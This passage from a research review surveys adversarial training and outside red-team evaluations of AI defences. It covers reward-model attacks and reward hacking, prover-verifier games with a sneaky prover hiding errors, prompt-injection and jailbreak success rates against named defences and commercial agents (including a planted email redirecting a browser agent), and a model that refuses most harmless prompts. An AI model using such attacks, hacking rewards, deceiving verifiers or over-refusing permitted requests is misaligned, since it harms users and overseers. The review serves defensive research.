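Adv-RM repairs a reward model by pairing each successful attack with an above-average ordinary response and labeling the ordinary response as better. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Bukharin and colleagues then used the repaired reward model for preference training on Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, peak performance improved only slightly. A developer who could stop ordinary training at its peak would therefore lose little by not using the repaired model, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge, which the developer doesn't have.

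The whole Adv-RM process took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final assistant worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike. Adv-RM also can't find a response that both reward models overrate.

### Adversarial training across text-scoring models

In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues pointed out that Adv-RM had not tested its reward models against standard attacks. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search model, because all three assign scores to text. An attack on any of them succeeds when a worse text outscores a better one, whatever the texts are about.

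They compared five ways of training:

- Crude edits insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- HotFlip, a forerunner of GCG, uses gradients to choose token swaps.
- Embedding perturbations work much as they do in CAT.
- Content injection inserts an unrelated sentence.
- Paraphrasing teaches the model to give similar scores to different wordings of the same text.

For crude edits, HotFlip and injection, the training adds a penalty whenever the altered text $\tilde y$ outscores the original $y$:

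$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. An altered text that scores lower than the original incurs no penalty. A combined version uses every method except paraphrasing, which had helped little.

The table shows attack success rates against reward models with 3 billion parameters, all trained at medium strength. In the first three attacks, a search alters a bad response for up to 512 steps, or until it outscores a good one. "Plausible word swaps" are replacements that a language model suggests. The last attack only has to raise a good response's score by adding an irrelevant sentence.

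| Training | Crude edits | HotFlip | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Content injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

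Each method protected best against attacks like those used in its training, and combining the methods gave the broadest protection. Searches for plausible word swaps still succeeded against the reward models almost every time, but they needed an average of 83 steps against the combined model, compared with 49 against the model without adversarial training.

These figures depend heavily on the attack's search budget. On one of the search models, training against crude edits appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. When Tamber and colleagues gave the attack more steps and more candidates per step, it succeeded 99.7% of the time before training and 78% after.

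Larger reward models were not reliably harder to fool. HotFlip succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter version of Skywork's second-generation reward model, 68% against the 3-billion version and 88% against the 8-billion version.

### Drift and preference in the trained assistants

Tamber and colleagues used the combined reward models, at medium and high strength, to train Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a reward model of the same size. They trained with two weights on the KL penalty and measured drift as the KL divergence per token from the starting model. Assistants tended to drift most with the ordinary reward model, less with the medium-strength one, and least with the high-strength one.

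An assistant that learned nothing would not drift at all, so response quality matters as well as low drift. Gemini 3 Flash compared the quality of the 8B assistants' answers to 1,774 prompts from two general benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard.

| Comparison between reward models | KL weight | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength against ordinary | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
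| Medium strength against ordinary | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High strength against ordinary | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High strength against ordinary | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| Medium against high strength | 0.01 | 45.6% | 11.0% | 43.4% |
| Medium against high strength | 0.02 | 42.1% | 14.7% | 43.2% |

The advantage over the ordinary reward model was statistically significant in all four comparisons, but small. On the judge's scale from −2 to 2, it averaged 0.07 points with the lower KL weight and 0.10 with the higher one. The differences between medium and high strength were not significant.

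This near-tie helps to explain where the improvement came from. The medium-strength 8B reward model was also more accurate than the untreated one on ordinary preference tests, averaging 67.8% against 66.9%, so its assistant might have improved for that reason alone. But the high-strength reward model averaged only 67.1%, and its assistant did just as well. Tamber and colleagues reasonably conclude that robustness has some benefit beyond accuracy, though one pair of reward models is not enough to be confident of this.

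### Prover-verifier games

When a task has right and wrong answers, the judge can be trained on whether solutions are correct instead of on another model's judgments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. The prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, writes solutions meant to convince the verifier. In the helpful role its solution should be correct, and in the sneaky role it should be incorrect. The verifier is a much smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

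In each round, a new verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it. If a solution is more convincing than average, by $v$ points, the prover's reward is

- $+v$ if the solution fits the role, meaning correct for helpful and incorrect for sneaky, and
- $-v$ if it doesn't.

A solution that is less convincing than average gets −1 in either role.

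A different reward, which put fitting the role ahead of being convincing, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions then differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Adv-RM may carry a similar risk, because its attacker's responses are always the rejected ones.

Unlike the zero-sum safety theorem, the theory behind this game does not assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. The verifier commits to a strategy first, and the prover responds to it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover is always correct and believed, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. The proof assumes that the prover can produce every possible solution, and training does not guarantee that the models reach such an equilibrium.

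To test whether the verifier became harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifiers from five rounds. The provers generally needed more training steps to exploit later verifiers. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three types of attack for as long as the test ran. Later verifiers also picked a correct solution more often from a set in which half were wrong. However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a sneaky prover of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes.

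### What happened when people did the checking

To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues collected almost 16,000 judgements from contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the prover had trained only for correctness, its solutions became long and strange, and contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the prover-verifier game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of correctness a legibility tax.

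Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that errors that fool a small verifier also fool people in a hurry. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

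The finding still complicates using the game as a safeguard, because the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In these experiments, the honest and deceptive roles shared one set of weights.

### From a better judge to a safer assistant

These experiments provide good evidence that a trained attacker can find flaws in reward models, and that training on those flaws delays reward hacking. They do not show that the resulting assistants resist jailbreaks, because none of the four papers tested them against any. Adv-RM's score on the safety part of RewardBench barely changed, from 85.4% to 85.1%. Tamber and colleagues tested their assistants on general requests and note that they did not directly study adversarial training for models that generate text. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used data on harmlessness as well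 as helpfulness, but warns that its method can't guarantee that an assistant never produces harmful output.

The benefit may not carry over automatically to co-training. Adv-RM's attacker changes only the response to an ordinary prompt, and most of Tamber and colleagues' methods also alter only the response. In co-training, the attacker writes the prompt, and an elaborate disguise could mislead the judge as well as the defender.

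Adv-RM and the penalty on altered text both target scores that are too high. Neither would fix a judge that scores harmless answers too low, so a defender trained on its scores could still learn to over-refuse. The verifier in the mathematics experiments learned from both kinds of error, but only because every problem had a known answer. Requests about medicine or computer security often have no agreed answer to train on.

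A direct test would run a method such as Self-RedTeam twice with the same prompts, once with an ordinary judge and once with an adversarially trained one. Researchers could then attack both defenders with PAIR and have a third judge or human raters score the responses. They could also count how many harmless requests each defender refused.

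## Tests by people who did not train the defence

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defences. They choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge, and they have little reason to keep improving an attack once it fails. Even researchers acting in good faith can get misleading results, because their idea of how attacks work shapes both the defence and the test. An attack they didn't think of will be missing from both.

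Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, point out that the same thing happened with image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They think language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were ten years ago. Researchers usually reuse a fixed set of old attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.

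The standard they propose comes from computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. A defence may still rely on attacks needing too much computation to be practical, as encryption does, but they would not count it as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker can succeed, which is a demanding standard. Their results don't measure how often ordinary misuse succeeds. They accept that even a breakable filter is useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a developer might still want a defence that takes a day to break, since most people would give up sooner.

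### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published their attacks on 12 defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. For defences that work alongside any model, the figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON's, which are for Llama 3.3 70B.

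| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training of the model itself | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
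| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other defences are mainly meant to stop prompt injection. The researchers picked the attack they thought would work best against each defence and mostly followed that defence's own test procedure, so the table is not a ranking of the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automatic scoring.

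Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising type of defence. Some systems, such as CaMeL, fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, so hidden instructions can't change what it does next. The attacks would have been certain to fail against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks, but because the study excluded them, it doesn't show that every known approach fails.

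The three automated attacks had very different budgets. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly revised an injection using at most 800 queries to the target, and progress usually stopped after 100 to 200. The reinforcement-learning attack trained an attacker model, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. The researchers used the third attack, GCG, only against RPO. With its usual settings, GCG makes 256,000 queries to find one 20-token string.

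Some of the defences also made the agent much less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of tasks with no defence but only 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching left task completion almost unchanged but gave almost no protection. The median successful search against Gemini took 14 queries with either defence, compared with 13 with no defence.

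### Defences trained into the model

Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are the closest of the 12 defences to the methods in the earlier sections, because they change the model's weights. All three train on adversarial examples made with a mixture of hand-written rules and optimisation. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, so its results can be compared with the original model's. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with no other defence in place. The medians include only successful searches.

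| Model | Success of fixed injections | Success of the search attack | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The search attack shows that Meta-SecAlign's training mainly made the weaknesses harder to find, although the fixed test suggests that it removed most of the vulnerability. Finding them takes only about 23 more queries, which is very little extra work for an automated attacker.

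GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack. When the researchers added other defences to it, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, well below most of the results for Gemini. These figures reflect both OpenAI's own safety training and the added defence. The 47% result was with Spotlighting, which did nothing useful for Gemini or Llama, so GPT-5 Mini itself probably accounts for most of the resistance. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't try one.

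Circuit breakers have been tested against attackers of very different strength. Paulus and colleagues tested RR, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with this method, on ready-made prompts, and found that HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded 7% of the time and DAN templates 1%. In the lifelong-alignment experiments of Wang, Qin and colleagues, a trained attacker with eight attempts per goal succeeded against RR on 73% of goals. The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 100% of HarmBench behaviours. The three tests used different goals and perhaps different versions of the model, but the difference in attackers probably explains at least part of such large gaps.

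Circuit breakers may stop most individual attempts even when the attack success rate over many attempts is 100%. That would help against an attacker who gives up after two or three.

### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, each of which combined an AgentDojo task with a leading model of the time, such as Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 or Grok 4. Some challenges had an added defence. Participants wrote text for the agent to come across during its task, watched what it did, and tried again. They beat every challenge, even though they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had an added defence.

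Earlier public contests, such as HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust, also produced many successful attacks, and Nasr and colleagues cite them as evidence that skilled people routinely outperform automated methods. Their own data are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, people succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. But a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

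The competition also shows that a success rate per attempt can be misleading. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. PromptGuard also appeared to make five of the six models in its challenge easier to attack. These defences probably did not help the attackers. Participants earned more for shorter prompts, so they had good reason to keep submitting variations on a prompt that already worked, and a few persistent people could have raised the rate substantially.

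At the other extreme, the attack success rate against two versions of GPT-5 was 0.0%, both with and without the Protect AI filter, even though participants beat every challenge. A few successes among a large number of attempts would round to zero. The rules for these figures may also have been stricter, because the competition normally required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's. A developer who wants to know whether an attack exists learns much more from the participants' successes than from these rates.

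### What this implies for co-training

None of the 12 defences is an assistant trained against a learning attacker, and Nasr and colleagues give a reason to expect such an assistant to do better. They write that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed, while searching for new attacks at every training step made them meaningfully robust, at least to the kind of attack searched for. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and the other co-training methods try to do the same for text, so the failure of Meta-SecAlign is weak evidence against them.

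Of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel is the closest to a co-trained one. It is a detector that receives a secret key and must repeat it while ignoring the text under inspection. If it fails, the text probably contains an injection. Its developers tuned the detector with a minimax objective to catch attacks adapted to it, and reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack evaded the detector every time and made the protected model carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model.

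The detector's failure fits the theory of these games, in which a defender's protection depends on how widely the attacker searches during training. But one detector is not much evidence about assistants, which can respond to an attack in many more ways.

### Self-RedTeam measured twice

Outside researchers have tested some co-trained assistants, mostly as baselines for their own methods. Paulus and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests, on Self-RedTeam, while developing AdvGame. For Qwen2.5 7B, they used a trained model that Self-RedTeam's developers had provided. The table shows each group's measurements of attack success before and after training, and the relative reduction.

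| Test | Liu and colleagues | Reduction | Paulus and colleagues | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 43% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 41% |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 42% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 47% |
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 30.3% → 17.9% | 41% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 43% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 43% | 36.3% → 36.3% | None |
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 39% | 45.0% → 37.2% | 17% |

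The first three rows are a fairly successful replication. The absolute rates differ, but both groups found that training removed a little over 40% of successful attacks with almost no increase in over-refusal. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, the trained model still answered 98.4% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, but its general ability declined. Its score fell from 89.8% to 80.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by three to four points on BIG-Bench Hard, Arena-Hard and IFBench, a test of following instructions.

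The results for DAN and PAIR are much less favourable to Self-RedTeam. A different or badly trained copy of the model is unlikely to explain this, because such a copy should also have done worse on the first three tests.

The difference in judges is the most likely cause of the disagreement on DAN. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether each response was harmful, in place of the evaluation software's usual judge and its check for refusals. If both groups ran the same model on the same prompts, GPT-4o must have labelled as harmful at least 14% of responses that the original test counted as safe. Some of these might begin with a refusal and then comply. Liu and colleagues also judged only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so they would have missed any harm that came later. However, the judges differed on the other fixed tests too, and there the two groups agree, so this explanation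 holds only if one judge makes errors particular to responses to DAN templates. Running both judges on one saved set of responses would be an easy way to settle the question.

Both groups used HarmBench's version of PAIR, and there is no clear sign that their judges differed. But PAIR succeeded against the original model 30.5% of the time in one test and 45.0% in the other, so something in the set-up must have differed. The attacking model, the number of attempts and the permitted response length could all matter.

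Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the smaller reduction. If attempts were independent, enough extra attempts to raise the attack success rate against the original model from 30.5% to 45.0% would raise the rate against the trained model from 18.5% to about 29%. Paulus and colleagues measured 37.2%. Perhaps their version of the attack was better at finding the weaknesses that remained after Self-RedTeam. TAP, which Liu and colleagues had not tried, gave a similar result. Its success rate fell only from 48.8% to 40.3%.

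### When the tester is a competitor

Paulus and colleagues had an interest in Self-RedTeam doing badly, because they were comparing it with their own method, AdvGame. Some evidence suggests that this didn't distort their results for Qwen. Three of the five tests agree with the original paper, and Paulus and colleagues thank Self-RedTeam's first author for his comments. They also published a result that doesn't favour AdvGame. GCG succeeded 23.4% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against AdvGame, compared with 61.6% against the original model. The difference between the two defences is only about six of HarmBench's 320 test behaviours, so they are best treated as equal. AdvGame's clear advantage against PAIR and TAP therefore doesn't extend to every adaptive attack.

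Self-RedTeam also did surprisingly well against GCG, even though its own attacker writes natural language. Training cut GCG's success by 62% but TAP's by only 17%, although TAP's prompts look much more like the training data. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore seems to be weak evidence of resistance to another.

Competitors can also weaken a baseline by giving it less attention than their own method. For Llama 3.1 8B, Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy of Self-RedTeam from the public code, and it was quite different from the one in the original paper.

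| Llama 3.1 8B after Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, without the supervised loss | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | 21.4% | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| DAN attacks | 23.9% | 24.6% | 32.3% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 93.6% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 21.4% | 17.7% | 13.1% |

On most of these measures, Paulus and colleagues' copy is closer to the version trained without the optional supervised loss. They may have left that loss out, or their settings may have differed in some other way. They tuned AdvGame extensively, and nothing suggests that they tuned Self-RedTeam as much. Their Llama results are therefore weak evidence of how much usefulness a model has to lose when trained with Self-RedTeam, but they do show that someone who runs the public code may not get the published model.

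The same problem can affect any comparison between rival methods. For example, La Malfa and colleagues measured a much higher WildJailbreak rate for the smallest Self-RedTeam model than its developers had. When outside testers disagree with the developers and with one another, the spread between the figures is a rough guide to how far to trust any one figure.

### Over-refusal that the developers did not report

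Outside tests can also reveal a defence's drawbacks. Paulus and colleagues ran the same tests on the released models from two other methods, latent adversarial training (LAT) and the lifelong-alignment method of Wang, Qin and colleagues. Both models are based on Llama 3 8B. The last row is for AdvGame's model, which is based on the similar Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Arena-Hard score |
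|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong alignment | 0.1% | 11.2% | 59.2% | 4.4% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 68.0% | 62.0% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0% |

The lifelong-alignment model resisted nearly every ready-made jailbreak, but it refused almost nine in ten harmless prompts written in the same style. It also refused about 40% of XSTest's safe prompts, although its developers had included XSTest in the training data to prevent over-refusal.

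LAT's 62% on XSTest falls between the almost complete compliance its developers reported for Llama 3 and the almost complete refusal Liu and colleagues found with Llama 3.1. This suggests that over-refusal is a real problem with LAT, but that the extreme refusal Liu and colleagues found was specific to the version they tested. The released model also scored only 15.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with more than 66% for the other defended models, so it may have problems besides over-refusal.

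Paulus and colleagues ran all their adaptive attacks on Self-RedTeam and AdvGame with default settings. Nasr and colleagues consider such general-purpose tests too weak because the attacks are not adjusted to the defence. PAIR's success rates of 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame are therefore lower bounds, and the gap between them might narrow against an attacker who had studied both methods. Meta-SecAlign looked nearly as secure as AdvGame until someone tailored an attack to it.

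## What developers report about deployed assistants

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all report training their commercial assistants on attacks. Their accounts mostly concern prompt injection, because these assistants now read email, browse the web and act on what they find. Most academic co-training experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The developers' reports are therefore the main evidence about large, current models working with the tools people use, although they are also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check.

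### Fine-tuning Gemini on successful attacks

Google DeepMind has published the fullest account, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It describes how the team attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5. In the test, a user asks the assistant to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that the attacker wrote. The conversation also contains a private item, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if the assistant sends that item to the attacker, by email or by writing it into the shared calendar event.

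The attacker has to find one injection that works in many conversations it has never seen, which is harder than making fresh attempts at every scenario. The attack success rate is the share of those conversations in which the best injection works, so at 50% a single message sent to many people could succeed against about half of them.

Three automated attacks searched for injections. TAP and Actor Critic wrote them in natural language, while Beam Search built them from random-looking tokens. When Gemini 2.0 had no defences, at least one of the three succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every setting. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

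Shi and colleagues then built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with many different tools and kinds of private data.
2. They ran the three attacks and used the injections that worked as seeds for a generator, which wrote thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a safe response by adding an explicit warning to the model's prompt. A separate model helped them keep only responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

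Fine-tuning on these examples taught Gemini to respond as if it had received the warning. The researchers also applied reinforcement learning, which doesn't need ready-made responses. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how far the protection extends to an unfamiliar tool.

### What happened when the attacks adapted

The first test reused injections that the researchers had optimised against Gemini 2.0. Its 1,799 prompts covered five tools that were not in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

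They then ran the three searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the results for passport numbers and the number of queries each search needed to find its best injection.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Queries | Gemini 2.5 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 2,700 | 53.6% | 2,160 |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 540 | 40.8% | 1,560 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 12,519 | 4.2% | 12,519 |
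| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 4,320 | 94.6% | 2,160 |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 16,740 | 59.6% | 12,480 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 125,188 | 0% | – |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%. That figure matches the average fall in percentage points, and Beam Search accounts for much of it. The average fall is about 29 points for the two natural-language attacks. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, and it needed half as many queries as against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

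Even these results may overstate the model's robustness, because its training data came from the same three attack methods used to test it. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues later succeeded every time against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo.

Shi and colleagues also tried adding the warning back at test time. It comes after the untrusted content and tells the model not to reveal private information. The next table shows TAP's success with the calendar tool.

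| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning alone removed 89 percentage points, compared with five for the newer model alone. But a blanket warning also hinders users who want the assistant to pass on private information, such as a passport number for a hotel booking. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning works this well partly because their test involves only one harmful action, and that it might do worse against attacks that chain several together.

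Google DeepMind reported no noticeable loss of general ability from adversarially training Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its public evidence is that the model matched other top models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. This shows that the finished model was good, but it might have been even better without the adversarial data.

Google's later models seem much harder to attack. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan found in December 2026 that injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result in its comparison. The worst was 94.3%, for an open model from Nvidia. However, the tracker tests finished models, so its results don't show how much of Argon's robustness came from adversarial training.

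### An attacker for OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more elaborate attacker. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a frontier language model to write injections against this agent. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retry several times before producing a final injection.

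This feedback addresses a difficulty that Shi and colleagues encountered. Their injections often led Gemini to email the attacker, but with "PLACEHOLDER" in place of the passport number. They couldn't find a reliable way to score such near misses, so they had trouble telling which injections were worth improving. A record of everything the agent did gives the attacker much more information. OpenAI also keeps the agent's full reasoning private, which should give its own attacker an advantage over outsiders.

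The attacker found injections that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that OpenAI had not seen from its human testers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The academic experiments used shorter tasks. Episodes in ARLAS, for example, lasted at most five steps.

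OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The same update also strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

We don't know how much any of this helped, because OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update, and a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that, after the update, the agent noticed the injection in the demonstration and flagged it to the user. The account is good evidence that a trained attacker can find realistic failures in a commercial product, but very weak evidence about the retrained agent.

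### OpenAI's figures for its 2026 models

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, have included some numbers on prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors. That test uses a fixed set of attacks and doesn't cover the browser.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks and prompt injections, but gives no attack success rates. OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" without explaining them. In the system card, OpenAI bases the claim about jailbreaks on offline tests and on a programme in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks and OpenAI fixes them. The tests repeat old jailbreaks to check that the fixes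 have lasted, and OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

The most specific result is OpenAI's report that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks asking for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that a model doesn't refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. Because these figures count refusals, they probably reflect the model more than the classifiers around it. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, so the improvement is less likely to be just extra caution.

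In October 2026 OpenAI reported that another model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 99.99% for robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% for robustness to injections in outside content. The figures come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), an article on a trade news site. The model therefore failed in 2.87% of the injection cases. If each case is a single attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

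### Training Claude on simulated web pages

In November 2025, Anthropic described how it trains Claude for browser use. During reinforcement learning, it exposes Claude to prompt injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they appear authoritative or urgent. Anthropic doesn't explain where the training injections come from or whether they change as Claude learns.

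It tested the browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines known techniques. The attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, and the figures below are success rates per attempt.

| Model | Model alone | With original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
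| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards include classifiers that scan everything Claude reads and change its behaviour when they detect an attack. The safeguards cut the attack success rate by at least 80% for every model, while moving from the weakest model to the strongest cut it by 42%. Anthropic tested each model with and without the safeguards, so the table isolates their effect quite well. It doesn't show how much of the difference between models is due to training, because Opus 4.5 differs from the others in many ways.

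A success rate of 1.4% per attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent and every environment equally vulnerable, an attacker with 100 attempts at each environment would break into about three quarters of them. The actual share is probably lower, but Anthropic did not publish it. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* puts the rate at 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100.

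Anthropic has since reported, in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, that it adds new attacks that succeed to a library that informs the training of later models and safeguards. Claude in Chrome also has protections that do not depend on the model's judgement, including blocked sites and, according to Anthropic's user guide, confirmation requests before certain high-risk actions.

### Claude Opus 5 and its successors

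Anthropic was publishing much more detail by 2026. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports separate tests for coding, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and browsing. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and ten in the browsing tests. The model reasoned at length before acting in all of these tests. Each cell below gives the success rate per attempt, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

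| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

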